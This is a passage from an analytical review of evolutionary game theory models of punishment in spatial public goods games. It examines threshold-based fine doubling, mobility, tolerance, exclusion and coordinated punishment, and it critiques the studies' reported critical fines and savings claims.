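At β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the break-even share of cooperators is 0.44, which lies between two players in five and three in five. With a threshold of one half, the majority rule therefore doubles fines only in groups where doubling helps, and the minority rule only where it hurts.

This match depends on the cost of punishment. The next table gives, for each group, the cost per unit of fine below which doubling helps.

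| Punishers and defectors in the group | Doubling helps if γ/β is below |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 |

A threshold of one half is right only when γ/β lies between 0.67 and 1.5. Lee and colleagues stayed within this range by varying β from 0.4 to 0.6 at γ = 0.4, which keeps the ratio between 0.67 and 1. If γ were much lower, say 0.1 at the same fines, doubling would help in every group that contains a punisher, even one with a single punisher and four defectors. The minority rule would then be better than steady punishment instead of worse, and punishers who always doubled would do even better against defectors. The case for selective fines depends on punishment reducing the punisher's payoff nearly as much as the defector's.

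The trigger counts everyone who contributes, but only responsive punishers double their fines. Suppose a group consists of one responsive punisher, two pure cooperators and two defectors. Under the majority rule the punisher doubles, which costs it another 0.8 but takes only another 0.5 from each defector, so it falls further behind the defectors. With two responsive punishers and one pure cooperator, doubling costs each punisher 0.8 and takes 1.0 from each defector, so each punisher gains 0.2 relative to each defector. Steady punishers also free-ride, since they benefit from the doubled fines but pay only the normal cost. In any single group with a defector in it, a responsive punisher who doubles earns less than a steady punisher, who earns less than a pure cooperator, so responsive punishers can win only by forming their own clusters.

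### The rules along a border

Whether they can hold it depends on the shape of the border with the defectors. The next table uses the same parameters, with incomes summed over all five groups and all contributors near the border assumed to follow the same strategy. Each entry shows how much more a contributor earns than the defector next to it on a straight border, at a corner, or beside a gap left by one converted front-row player.

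| Strategy of the contributors | Straight border | Corner | Beside a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperators | 0.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Steady punishers | 1.2 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Responsive, majority rule | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Responsive, minority rule | 1.1 | −2.8 | −2.2 |

The difference between steady punishers and those who follow the minority rule is small on a straight border but large on a ragged one. Contributors who follow the majority rule are ahead in all three places, including the corners and gaps where steady punishers lose. The majority rule therefore also repairs broken borders, as Perc and Szolnoki's gatekeepers do, although it has no special response to a breach. A defector who takes over a front-row site is still in several groups with three or four contributors, and fines double in all of those groups.

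The number of punishers who fine the same defector explains most of the difference. On a straight border, the majority rule doubles fines in groups centred on front-row cooperators, each with four punishers and one defector. Each front-row defector receives four extra fines, while each front-row punisher pays three extra costs, because a second-row punisher pays the fourth. The minority rule doubles fines in groups centred on front-row defectors, each with one punisher and four defectors. Each front-row punisher pays four extra costs, but each front-row defector receives only three extra fines, because the fourth falls on a second-row defector, with which no contributor compares incomes.

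### The critical fines

Lee and colleagues gave each strategy a quarter of the lattice at random and let the population evolve for 100,000 Monte Carlo steps, with thirty runs for each value of the fine. At r = 2.5 and γ = 0.4, the results were:

| | Majority rule | Minority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical fine β | about 0.46 | about 0.54 |
| Largest strategy just above it | responsive punishers | steady punishers |
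| The other punishers | steady punishers, fewer than the responsive ones throughout | responsive punishers, around one percent at the largest fines |

Under the majority rule, the population shifts abruptly at the critical fine, from one dominated by defectors to one in which responsive punishers hold a large part of the lattice. As the fine rises further, their share peaks and then declines, while steady punishers and the remaining pure cooperators gain.

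The corner arithmetic predicts that contributors who follow the majority rule start to win at corners when β passes 0.453, almost exactly the simulated 0.46. But it also predicts that steady punishers lose at corners until β reaches 0.65, whereas they win at 0.54 in the simulations with the minority rule. The first match may therefore be luck, since the arithmetic leaves out the straight stretches of real borders and the pure cooperators in real populations.

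The critical fines held up in several checks. The difference between the rules persisted when Lee and colleagues changed the side of the lattice from 600 to 1,200 sites and the noise K from 0.05 to 0.5. The range of K matters because most older papers use 0.5. They also repeated the sweep with rare mutations, giving every player a one-in-a-million chance per step of switching strategy at random, or about 1.4 switches per step on the largest lattice. The critical fines and the final shares did not change.

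The size of the majority rule's advantage depends on how the population is arranged at the start. When the lattice began as 20 × 20 blocks, each filled with a single strategy, the critical fine for the minority rule fell from 0.54 to about 0.51. Lee and colleagues infer that part of the gap between the rules comes from rough borders. This may be because, as the table above shows, the minority rule costs contributors little on straight fronts and a lot at corners and gaps. If the threshold for the majority rule stayed at 0.46, that rule would keep its advantage, but the gap would shrink from 15% to about 10%.

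Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies*, had already seen straight borders make weak punishers look stronger than they are. They tested cooperators who punish with different probabilities, from never to always. When they started with straight borders, every class of punisher gained a little ground against defectors at first, including classes that later lost all their territory. Those classes began to retreat once random copying had made the border irregular.

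### What the final shares mean

Once the last defector is gone, contributors copy one another at random, as in the voter model, and a strategy's expected share no longer changes. The final shares therefore reflect the share each strategy held when the defectors died out. This supports a narrower conclusion than that of Lee and colleagues, who take the lasting lead of responsive punishers over steady ones as evidence that sensitivity to context is a fundamental evolutionary advantage.

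Chen and colleagues found the same drift among their punishers, and it explains why the share of responsive punishers declines at high fines. In their simulations, the best class of punisher outperformed the others only while defectors survived. When it eliminated defectors too quickly, weaker classes remained permanently. A higher fine eliminates defectors sooner, so responsive punishers have less time to gain on steady ones.

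One of Lee and colleagues' runs also goes against the rule that steady punishers never overtake responsive ones. It started with each of the four strategies in its own horizontal band on a 200 × 200 lattice at β = 0.5. Under the majority rule, defectors died out, leaving 49.5% steady punishers, 43.0% responsive punishers and 7.5% pure cooperators. If the bands lay in the order in which Lee and colleagues list them, defectors initially touched pure cooperators on one side and responsive punishers on the other, while steady punishers had no contact with defectors and no punishment costs. That would have protected steady punishers at the start, so the run is weak evidence about which kind of punisher is better. It does show that the starting arrangement can change which punishers end up more common, even when it doesn't change what happens to defectors.

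### What the 15% saving compares

In the preprint's abstract, Lee and colleagues state that context-sensitive punishment eliminates defectors at fines 15% lower than uniform enforcement. But the 15% is the drop from 0.54 under the minority rule to 0.46 under the majority rule, and the minority rule is not uniform, because its punishers double their fines in groups where cooperators are the minority. In the conclusion, Lee and colleagues describe the losing design as one that escalates indiscriminately, but the minority rule is as selective as the majority rule.

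Testing the claim requires a comparison with a population in which steady punishers are the only punishers, but Lee and colleagues report no such run. That population must have a critical fine at some values of r and γ, because steady punishers win unaided in simulations by Helbing and colleagues when fines are large enough.

A strategy's success or failure in a mixed population is a poor guide to how it does alone. The minority-rule runs are therefore not a reliable substitute for runs with steady punishers alone, even though the responsive punishers nearly vanish and the steady punishers win. The steady punishers start with a quarter of the lattice and share it with players who impose double fines in some places before disappearing. In work by Chen and colleagues, at r = 3.5 and a fine of 0.42, cooperators who punished 60% of the time lost to defectors on their own, even when they started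 in the majority. Alongside cooperators who always punished, they survived and ended up with almost half of the lattice, because they held out just long enough for the constant punishers to eliminate the defectors. Cooperators who punished 40% of the time collapsed before this could happen.

In the abstract of the published version, Lee and colleagues put the saving relative to uniform enforcement at 8% instead of 15%, without explaining the change there. This version appeared in *Applied Mathematics and Computation*, in an issue dated 1 January 2026 in a bibliography of the journal (Beebe, 2026). If the critical fine for the majority rule is still 0.46, a saving of 8% implies a uniform threshold of 0.50, midway between the two rules, and the minority rule would need a fine 8% higher than steady punishers do. The difference between the two rules' critical fines, 0.54 − 0.46, is also 0.08,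 so the new figure might be that gap in absolute terms. Until someone publishes the uniform run, 8% is the better number to quote because it is the one in the published version.

Both percentages also refer to the normal fine, but at the majority rule's threshold most defectors at the border pay double that. With β = 0.46, responsive punishers take 0.92 from each defector in any group with three or more contributors, while steady punishers at β = 0.54 take 0.54. The majority rule succeeds at a lower base rate by charging much more in the groups that determine the outcome. An authority that adopted it would have to be able to impose the double fine, and "15% lower" would mislead the people who had to pay.

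### Does it reduce what punishers spend?

Lee and colleagues promise lower sanctioning costs in the paper's title, and in the preprint's conclusion they suggest that institutions could cut enforcement costs by 15%. A lower critical fine does not imply this. Lowering β reduces the defector's loss, but γ stays at 0.4 throughout the sweep, so a punisher pays the same for each act of punishment at β = 0.46 as at β = 0.54.

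Responsive punishers pay more per round than steady ones. On a straight border at γ = 0.4, a steady punisher in the front row pays 2.8 per round, one who follows the majority rule pays 4.0, and one who follows the minority rule pays 4.4. At a corner, the three costs are 4.0, 5.2 and 6.8. The majority rule could still be cheaper overall if it eliminated defectors much sooner, because nobody pays anything after that. Finding out would require adding up the costs over a whole run, because the total can't be worked out from the critical fines.

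The majority rule does not fix the total amount of punishment, although Lee and colleagues also describe it as reallocating "an unchanged punishment budget" to the places where fines do most good. Doubling comes on top of normal fines, so the total depends on how many groups qualify. At a random start, three quarters of the players contribute, so a responsive punisher finds at least two other contributors in about 95% of its groups. In the first round, punishers therefore double their fines almost everywhere under the majority rule and almost nowhere under the minority rule. Some of the majority rule's success from random starts may come from heavier punishment in the opening rounds, before defectors have had time to spread. A run with steady punishers who always charge the doubled fine and pay the doubled cost would help to separate the effect of heavier fines from the effect of placing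 them well.

### Enforcing at the border or in defector strongholds

Lee and colleagues explain the mechanism using snapshots of the lattice. They ran each rule from the four bands and from a random start, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4 at r = 2.5. Under the majority rule, the banded run developed a thin layer of responsive punishers at the front, which protected the cooperators behind it and advanced into the area held by defectors. The random run produced small clusters of cooperators whose edges filled with responsive punishers, until the clusters joined into a network and drove out the defectors. Under the minority rule, defectors won both runs, and in the banded one they had taken over the whole lattice well before step 3,000. Since 0.5 lies between the two critical fines, the winners were already known from the sweep, so the snapshots illustrate how each side wins but add no evidence for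 the gap.

Lee and colleagues argue that the majority rule works because responsive punishers stay inactive in areas dominated by defectors and save their resources for places where cooperation has already taken hold. Under the minority rule, punishers use their resources deep inside those areas, where defectors are unlikely to convert and soon relapse if they do.

Responsive punishers never stop fining. In a group dominated by defectors, a punisher who follows the majority rule charges the normal fine and pays the normal cost, like any steady punisher. At β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, a single punisher surrounded by defectors fines them twenty times per round across its five groups. Under the majority rule it pays 8.0 for this and earns −10.5, while the defectors next to it earn 0. Under the minority rule, which doubles the fine here, it pays 16.0 and earns −18.5, while its neighbours earn −1.0.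 Doubling the fine raises the punisher's cost, but under either rule it will copy a defector at the first comparison.

Punishers also can't spend much on fines deep inside defector territory once the strategies have separated into regions. A punisher can fine only members of its own groups, so from the edge of a region of cooperators it reaches only the first two rows of defectors. In the striped run, the defectors' band starts with no punishers inside it. Both rules therefore direct nearly all of the extra fines to the same border. They differ in whether punishers double their fines in the groups on their own side of it, where several of them fine the same defector, or in the groups on the far side, where each of them fines several defectors alone. The mechanism is therefore better described as punishing alongside other punishers than as punishing at the border.

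The feedback that Lee and colleagues describe works in both directions. Each defector who converts adds a contributor to five groups, and some of these groups may go from two contributors to three, which doubles the fines on the remaining defectors and makes the next conversion more likely. But when a cooperator in a group with three contributors defects, the group drops below the threshold, and the fines return to the normal rate just as the defectors are gaining. In Perc and Szolnoki's model, the same loss raises the fines. Fines that rise when cooperators gain and fall when they lose ground should produce a sudden switch between cooperators losing and winning, and the abrupt transition at 0.46 is consistent with that.

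Based on their simulations, Lee and colleagues recommend that institutions tie penalties to measured compliance, send inspectors to the boundaries between mostly compliant and mostly non-compliant areas, and avoid flooding chronically non-compliant areas with sanctions. They mention tax evasion, littering and vaccination as possible applications.

This advice depends on two assumptions that are doubtful outside the model. The first is that punishment costs the punisher nearly as much as it costs the offender. A parking ticket or an automated tax penalty costs the authority a small fraction of what the offender pays, and when the ratio of γ to β is below 0.25, doubling is worthwhile even where one punisher faces four defectors. The second is that punishers live off the same income as everyone else and give up punishing when they fall behind. Enforcement in strongholds fails in the model because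 the lone punisher grows poor and copies its neighbours, but a salaried inspector in a district full of tax evaders does not start evading tax because the evaders are richer. The advice fits volunteers better, such as residents who confront litterers or fishers who report one another, because they bear the costs themselves and may well stop if they have no support. Experiments on norm enforcement could test whether they do.

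Part of the case against targeting strongholds still applies when fines have to come from a group of neighbours. Each neighbour's effort counts for more where others join in, and doubling the effort of one person facing four offenders is rarely a good use of that person's resources. For this kind of informal enforcement, the model supports first building a majority at the edge of a compliant area and then moving outwards.

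### Where cooperation needs no help

Lee and colleagues repeated the four snapshot runs at r = 4.0, where pure cooperators can survive without punishment. They raised the cost to γ = 0.9 and kept the fine at 0.5, so punishing a defector cost the punisher almost twice as much as the defector lost. The final shares in the figure captions are nearly the same for all runs.

| Start and rule | Defectors | Pure cooperators | Steady punishers | Responsive punishers |
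|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands, majority rule | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.043 |
| Bands, minority rule | 0.492 | 0.508 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, majority rule | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Random, minority rule | 0.487 | 0.513 | 0 | 0 |

Under the minority rule, all punishers die out, leaving the ordinary game between cooperators and defectors. Under the majority rule, a few responsive punishers survive. In the random run, about 240 of the 40,000 players are responsive punishers, and the share of defectors is 0.7 percentage points lower than with no punishers left. These are single runs on a small lattice, so this difference may be noise. Defectors occupy almost half of the lattice in both cases.

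The text of the preprint does not match these figures. For the banded run under the majority rule, it gives a defector share of 0.49 and a responsive punisher share of 0.0043, which is a tenth of the punisher share in the caption. For the minority rule, Lee and colleagues describe the banded run as ending with mostly defectors and a few small clusters of cooperators, and the random run as ending with almost all cooperators and rare defectors. The captions give about 49% defectors for both runs. The captions are more believable because neither run has any punishers left, so both have become the same game with the same parameters and their outcomes should agree, as they do in the captions.

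The claim that the majority rule keeps a strategic advantage at high synergy has little support. Lee and colleagues conclude in their preprint that the efficiency gain is roughly 15% for all the costs and synergy factors they explored, but when discussing the random run they say the gap narrows at r = 4.0.

The majority rule achieves so little here because it doubles fines even in groups below the break-even share of punishers. At β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 that share is 0.64, so doubling helps only in groups with four punishers and one defector. The rule also doubles fines in groups with three punishers and two defectors, where doubling lowers each punisher's payoff by 1.8 and each defector's by only 1.5. On a straight border at r = 4.0, pure cooperators earn 3.8 more than the opposing defectors, steady punishers 1.0 more, and responsive punishers under the majority rule 0.3 more. A pure cooperator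 would therefore do better in the front row than either kind of punisher.

### Moving the threshold

Lee and colleagues fixed the threshold at one half. For future research, they propose letting it evolve, replacing the sudden doubling with a gradual increase, and testing the rule on other networks. The table of cost ratios suggests how an evolving threshold would behave. When γ/β is between 1.5 and 4, which includes the runs at r = 4.0, punishers should double the fine only in groups with four contributors. The threshold should be three contributors when the ratio is between 0.67 and 1.5, and two when it is between 0.25 and 0.67. Below 0.25, punishers should double the fine whenever there is a defector to punish. Groups of five allow only these four thresholds, and Lee and colleagues have published their C++ code, so this experiment and the missing run with steady punishers alone would both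 be easy to carry out.

Pure cooperators and steady punishers will raise these values, because their contributions count towards the threshold but they do not impose doubled fines. A trigger that counted only other responsive punishers would match the arithmetic more closely, since their number determines whether doubling is worthwhile.

The closest published work that varies a threshold, *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment* (2024), bases punishment on a player's reputation rather than the make-up of the group. A higher reputation threshold raised cooperation substantially when punishment was also stringent. However, raising a reputation threshold puts more players at risk of punishment, while raising the share of contributors needed for doubling means that fines double in fewer groups. The result therefore does not establish what share the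 majority rule should require.

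## Punishers that hold back when defectors are too many

Under Lee and colleagues' majority rule, a punisher surrounded by defectors still loses the usual payoff for each one it fines, although the fines have no effect. A punisher can cap that loss by moving away, sitting out the game or switching to another sanction when its group contains more than a set number of defectors. But if it just stops fining above that number, defectors go unpunished where they are most concentrated.

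### Fining a few defectors and leaving many

Cong, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games*, gave punishers a choice between fining and moving away. Their square lattice has empty sites, and only half of the sites hold a player. Each player has eight neighbouring sites, including the diagonal ones, so a group has about five members on average. Play proceeds as follows:

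1. The members of a group play the public goods game and share the multiplied pool.
2. Each punisher counts the defectors in the group. If there are θ or fewer, it stays, takes β from each defector and pays γ for each.
3. If there are more than θ, it fines nobody and moves to a random empty site next to its own.
4. Once each player has organised one game on average, all players compare incomes with a random neighbour and may copy it, with noise K = 0.1.

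Fines and costs again apply to each act of punishment and are not divided by four. With θ = 0, a punisher leaves as soon as it meets one defector. With θ as large as the group, it is a steady punisher. A punisher decides whether to leave only after the game, when it has already contributed and received its share, so by leaving it avoids the cost of fining in that round and further exploitation by the same neighbours later.

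Cong and colleagues first let equal numbers of punishers and defectors compete. At γ = 0.7 and β = 1, an intermediate θ let punishers take over at the lowest synergy factor. When the cost of punishing was low, the best policy was always to stay and fine defectors. Leaving at the first defector was never the best policy, whatever the cost of punishing, because constant movement mixes the population and breaks up the clusters that protect contributors. At r = 2, defectors beat punishers that left at the first defector at every fine and cost tested.

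As with the threshold for doubling fines, the best limit depends on the cost of punishing. In a group of p punishers and d defectors, a punisher who fines earns βp − γd − 1 more than a defector, whatever r is. The table gives this difference for groups of five at β = 1.

| Punishers and defectors | Nobody fines | Fining at γ = 0.7 | Fining at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | −1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
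| 3 and 2 | −1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | −2.8 | −1.2 |

At γ = 0.7, fining improves the punishers' position only against one or two defectors, so they do better to hold back when there are three or more. At γ = 0.3, fining hurts only a lone punisher facing four defectors, and only slightly, so a limit on fining would help little.

The limit also makes defection most profitable for the player whose switch takes the group over it. In a group of three punishers and two defectors with r = 2, γ = 0.7 and θ = 2, each punisher earns −1.2 and each defector −1.8. If one punisher defects, the group has three defectors, all fining stops, and the new defector earns 0.8. Under steady punishment it would earn −1.2, the same as before it switched.

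Once the last contributor has moved away, the pool is empty and the defectors earn nothing. But they have no better-paid contributors next to them to copy, so a stronghold of defectors can persist until a cluster of punishers expands to its edge.

### When punishers start out rare

A few punishers scattered among defectors would seem to gain the most from leaving. Cong and colleagues tested this with low-cost punishment (γ = 0.3, β = 1), varying the initial share of punishers from 0.1% to 50%. They recorded the synergy factors at which punishers became established, with a final share of 1%, and dominant, with a final share of 99%.

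Punishers who tended to stay gained a foothold at a lower r than those who tended to leave, whatever their initial share. Punishers who left more readily came to dominate at a lower r when their initial share was below about 4%, while those who stayed did so when it was above 4%. In the abstract, Cong and colleagues write that mobility gives punishers no further advantage when punishing lowers their own payoff only slightly, even if they are initially rare. This holds for gaining a foothold, but not for dominance when punishers start below about 4%.

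The two measures may differ because of how Cong and colleagues averaged their results. Where runs ended with a single surviving strategy, they averaged the outcomes of 50 to 2,000 runs. An average share of 1% can therefore mean that punishers won one run in a hundred, and a share of 99% that they won nearly all of them. If so, rare punishers who stay occasionally win at a low r, while those who leave need a higher r but then win more reliably. Chance certainly has a large effect at the lowest shares, because 0.1% of the 5,000 to 80,000 players on a lattice is only 5 to 80 punishers.

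### The best punisher may be one who never punishes

Adding pure cooperators changes the best limit. Cong and colleagues started these runs with half defectors, a quarter punishers and a quarter pure cooperators. Defectors won at the lowest values of r, punishers won at higher values, and pure cooperators won alongside a minority of punishers at the highest. At low r, pure cooperators died out and an intermediate limit was again best. At high r, punishers were most numerous with θ = 0.

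However, a punisher with θ = 0 is in effect a cooperator that leaves any group containing a defector, so it never fines anybody. The second-order problem therefore returns at high r, where clustering is enough to defeat defectors and the most successful "punishers" are those that never punish. Higher limits also helped pure cooperators, which could survive at a lower r when punishers stayed and fined defectors.

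In a last test, five kinds of punisher, with θ from 0 to 4, competed at the same time with pure cooperators and defectors. Pure cooperators won at very high r. At lower r, the most common punishers had a high limit when γ was 0.3 and an intermediate limit when γ was 0.9. This agrees with the separate runs, so the best limit does not seem to depend on whether punishers with different limits compete with each other.

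Other researchers have reversed the threshold, so that punishers hold back when defectors are few. In *Tolerance-based punishment and cooperation in spatial public goods game*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) started from the observation that people tolerate some free-riding before they punish. Their cooperators punish according to a tolerance threshold, so they punish less often, and full cooperation can hold under adverse conditions. These punishers save money on isolated defectors and spend it where there are many. The table suggests that this should work badly when punishing is expensive. Lee and colleagues' minority rule, which also concentrates fines among defectors, did worse than its opposite.

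### Sitting out the game

A contributor that meets too many defectors can also stay where it is and refuse to play. In models of voluntary participation, a loner takes a small fixed income, usually 1, instead of playing. Loners do better than defectors who have nobody to exploit, defectors do better than cooperators, and cooperators who play among themselves do better than loners. This cycle lets cooperation persist at low r, but the average income never rises above the loner's 1, so the population does no better than if everyone stayed out of the game.

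*Benefits of tolerance in public goods games* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2015) adds tolerant players, who contribute if a group contains fewer than H defectors and otherwise act as loners. They pay an inspection cost in every group, whether or not they play. Only participants share the pool, and a lone contributor gets its contribution back unmultiplied by the synergy factor.

On the lattice, H = 2 worked best, and tolerant players survived even when inspection cost nearly as much as the contribution. At H = 1 they only replaced the loners in the cycle, and at H = 4 defectors exploited them too often. At a low inspection cost of 0.04, a suitable H brought the average income close to what a population of pure cooperators would earn, and the gain was largest at low r.

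Incomes in a single group show how tolerance keeps defectors rare without eliminating them. With H = 2, r = 2.7 and an inspection cost of 0.15, one defector among four tolerant players earns 2.16, while the tolerant players earn 1.01 each. With two defectors and three tolerant players, the tolerant players withdraw and earn 0.85 each, and the defectors earn nothing. A defector therefore earns more than the tolerant players only when it is the only defector in the group, which fits the stable mixture of the two strategies in Szolnoki and Chen's simulations at these values.

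Withdrawing differs from fining mainly in its effect on pure cooperators. Suppose a group has two tolerant players, one pure cooperator and two defectors. The table gives each player's income if the tolerant players stay in and if they withdraw.

| Player | Tolerant players stay in | Tolerant players withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant player | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Pure cooperator | 0.62 | −0.67 |
| Defector | 1.62 | 0.33 |

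If the two tolerant players were punishers instead, the pure cooperator would still earn 0.62 however much they fined the defectors, which is more than the punishers would earn. When the tolerant players withdraw, they secure a decent income and leave the pure cooperator, a second-order free-rider, to suffer with the defectors. Fining has neither effect, and these two effects explain why a limit of two defectors is worth having even when inspection is expensive.

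Szolnoki and Perc (2016) also see this as a drawback in *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game*, since a player who abstains also punishes cooperators. Withdrawal also lowers the group's total payoff, which in the example is 4.8 if the tolerant players stay in and 1.7 if they withdraw. Szolnoki and Chen conclude that tolerance tames defection "without losing well-being", but this is true of the population only because few groups reach the limit once defectors are rare.

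Szolnoki and Perc let tolerant players with all five possible limits, from 0 to 4, compete against each other and against cooperators, defectors and loners. Low limits won at low r and higher ones as r rose, because a more productive pool makes up for more missing contributions. Players with a limit of 4, who withdraw only when everyone else in the group defects, never survived. When defectors coexisted with tolerant players with a limit of 2, the games that took place had close to five participants on average. The tolerant players therefore contributed almost only when they were grouped with others of their type.

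Usually a single limit survived, but near r = 3 and an inspection cost of 0.35, players with limits of 1 and 2 together eliminated all defectors. Those with a limit of 2 removed the pure cooperators and loners, and those with a limit of 1 then beat the defectors. At some parameter values, this always happened on lattices of 6,000 × 6,000 sites but never on lattices of 500 × 500, because on the small lattices the players with a limit of 1 died out before the pure cooperators did. Cong and colleagues' lattices had at most 400 sites a side, and they report no block tests, so their runs with several kinds of punisher could contain similar errors.

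### Judging a group by its reputation

In *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment* (*Chaos*, 2025), the threshold applies to the players' past conduct. Each player has a reputation between 0 and 20, which rises by 1 when the player contributes and falls by 1 otherwise. An outside institution fines each defector in a group an amount b only if the group's average reputation is below a threshold R0.

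Tolerance here protects defectors in groups with few defectors, whereas Cong and colleagues' model spares those in groups with many. The institution can fine defectors in the worst groups because doing so lowers no player's payoff. There are therefore no punishers' losses to limit and no second-order free-rider problem.

Players also imitate differently. A player's fitness, the quantity that imitators compare, is

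δ × income + (1 − δ)(R − R0)/20,

where R is the player's reputation and δ is the weight on income. When δ was below 0.36, reputation mattered so much that everybody ended up cooperating at every threshold. The remaining simulations used δ = 0.5, on a small 60 × 60 lattice. With that weight, the largest possible difference in reputation counts as much as one unit of total income. R0 itself cancels out when two players compare fitness, so changing the threshold affects the outcome only through the fines.

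With R0 = 1 and no fine, cooperators needed r = 2.8 to survive. A fine of 0.25 lowered this to about 2.1 and a fine of 0.5 to about 1.1. With a fine of 0.75, they survived even at r = 1. (The figure's caption lists the first three values in reverse order, which contradicts the text and the model's logic.) With R0 = 4, any of these fines kept cooperators alive at low r.

In snapshots at r = 2.5 and b = 0.2, cooperators died out when R0 was 0 and nobody was liable to a fine, formed clusters when it was 4 or 12, and took over completely when it was 16. A higher R0 probably helps cooperators because it extends fines to defectors at the border with cooperators, where players choose between the two strategies. A single long-standing contributor with a reputation of 20 raises the average of a group of five to at least 4. With R0 = 1 or 4, such a group escapes, so fines fall mostly on defectors deep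 inside their own territory, who have no cooperators nearby to copy. With R0 = 16, a group needs about four long-standing contributors to escape, so most defectors at the border have to pay.

### Fining a few defectors and excluding many

The last response to a large number of defectors is to exclude them from the pool. Excluders bear a cost for each defector they exclude, but the remaining players then share the whole pool. In *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game* (2017), excluders on a square lattice act whenever they meet a defector, and defectors die out if the cost of exclusion is low enough.

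In *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with conditional peer exclusion*, Quan, Li and Wang (2019) had excluders act only when the number of defectors in the group exceeded a tolerance threshold. This greatly lowered the synergy factor that cooperation needs, even when exclusion often failed or was relatively costly. Cooperation did best when tolerance was low, meaning that excluders acted against almost every defector, so the result is better evidence for exclusion than for having a threshold.

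Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games with switching between punishment and exclusion*, combined fining and exclusion in a well-mixed population. Their switching players fine defectors when there are fewer than T of them in the group and exclude them otherwise, as an environmental agency might fine a few polluting firms but close them down when pollution becomes widespread. Groups have five members and r is 3. Switching players pay 0.4 for each defector they fine or exclude, plus 0.1 for monitoring, and each fine takes 0.4 from the defector.

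| Threshold T | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 (always fine) | Everybody defects |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Pure cooperators, defectors and switching players coexist stably |
| 0 (always exclude) | The shares of the three strategies oscillate |

Defectors remained the most common strategy at T = 3 and T = 2, and pure cooperators overtook them only at T = 1. When switching players paid into a common fund instead of acting individually, the stable mixture appeared already at T = 4, and lower thresholds again raised the share of pure cooperators.

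Exclusion works in groups with too many defectors for fining to work. A lone switching player who fines four defectors earns −2.1, while each defector earns 0.2. If it excludes them instead, it earns 0.3 and they earn nothing, so switching players can spread from very small numbers. The threshold here limits the punisher's losses while still punishing defectors.

This advantage depends on the assumption in Liu and colleagues' model that a player who has excluded everybody else still gets back three times its own contribution. Szolnoki and Chen do not apply the synergy factor to a lone contribution, so that nobody profits from playing a public goods game alone. Under that rule, the lone excluder would earn −1.7 and could not invade a population of defectors. Exclusion would then need a second contributor in the group, much as fining needs a second punisher.

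The payoff formulas also contradict each other in groups with exactly T defectors. The contributors' formula counts all the defectors in the group, but a defector's formula counts only the others. Contributors therefore receive the full pool as if they had excluded the defectors, while each defector still receives a share and pays fines. With T = 1, a group of one defector and four switching players pays out 14.4 from a pool of 12. The formulas agree when T is 0 or 5, so the outcomes at those two extremes stand. For values of T in between, a consistent rule would change the incomes in every group with exactly T defectors, which could shift the mixtures Liu and colleagues report.

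## Punishment that depends on how many others punish

When fining greatly reduces a punisher's own payoff, punishers gain on defectors only where several of them fine the same defectors. Lee and colleagues' majority rule reflects this only indirectly, because it counts all contributors. The number of punishers in the group is a more direct trigger, and three teams of modellers have used it in quite different ways.

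### A quorum for punishment

In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) model punishers who act only when enough others are willing to punish. Groups of 18 form at random from a large population and stay together for 25 rounds on average. In the first round, each punisher gives up some payoff to signal that it is willing to punish. If at least τ other members signal, the punishers contribute and punish everyone who does not contribute. If fewer do, the punishers defect and punish nobody, so a lone punisher loses only the payoff it gave up to signal. Players of the other type neither signal nor contribute at first, but once punished they contribute in later rounds.

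Punishers also lose less payoff when they act together. If p of them punish the same target, each loses k/p², where k is what a lone punisher would lose. Four punishers therefore lose k/4 in total.

Punishing benefits the punisher only in a group with exactly τ + 1 punishers, where the quorum fails if one drops out and the group loses the gains from cooperation. With fewer punishers, their signals have no effect, and with more, each would do better to leave the punishing to the others. This leads to two stable outcomes, a population without punishers and a mixture of punishers and nonpunishers. A higher quorum raises the share of punishers in the mixture, but also the initial share needed to reach it.

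Rare punishers can spread if group members are slightly related. With a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups, and a contribution worth four times its cost to the group, punishers invade when the quorum τ is between 1 and 3. If a contribution is worth only twice its cost, they cannot invade. At τ = 3, groups reach about two thirds of the gains that higher quorums would bring.

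Second-order free-riders, who contribute whenever they see a quorum but never punish, do little damage here. They replace the other non-punishers, and the share of punishers stays about the same because every punisher is still needed in groups that just meet the quorum.

The model leaves out defectors who punish. McCabe (2014), in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, let both cooperators and defectors coordinate punishment. Coordinated punishers could still invade defectors who do not punish, but not defectors who coordinate to punish cooperators.

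### Fines in proportion to the number of punishers

In most lattice models, a punished defector starts contributing only by copying a neighbour, so punishers need to earn more than the defectors beside them. Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation*, studied a model of this kind, where punishment increases gradually with the number of other punishers rather than requiring a quorum.

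Their lattice starts with equal numbers of defectors, pure cooperators, steady punishers and proportional punishers ("conditional" in the paper). A proportional punisher fines every defector in its group, but both the fine and its own cost grow with the number of punishers there. Take a group with N contributors and d defectors, in which P players punish, s of them steadily and q proportionally. The payoffs are

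- rN/5 − 1 for a pure cooperator,
- rN/5 − 1 − γd/4 for a steady punisher,
- rN/5 − 1 − (P/4)γd/4 for a proportional punisher,
- rN/5 − (β/4)(s + qP/4) for a defector.

Here β and γ are divided by four, the standard scaling. Szolnoki and Perc describe the fine as proportional to the number of *other* punishers, but their formulas also count the punisher itself, so a lone proportional punisher still fines at a quarter of the full rate.

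Both kinds of punisher bear the same cost per unit of fine, so they differ only in how much they fine in each group. The table compares them in groups that contain only defectors and one kind of punisher.

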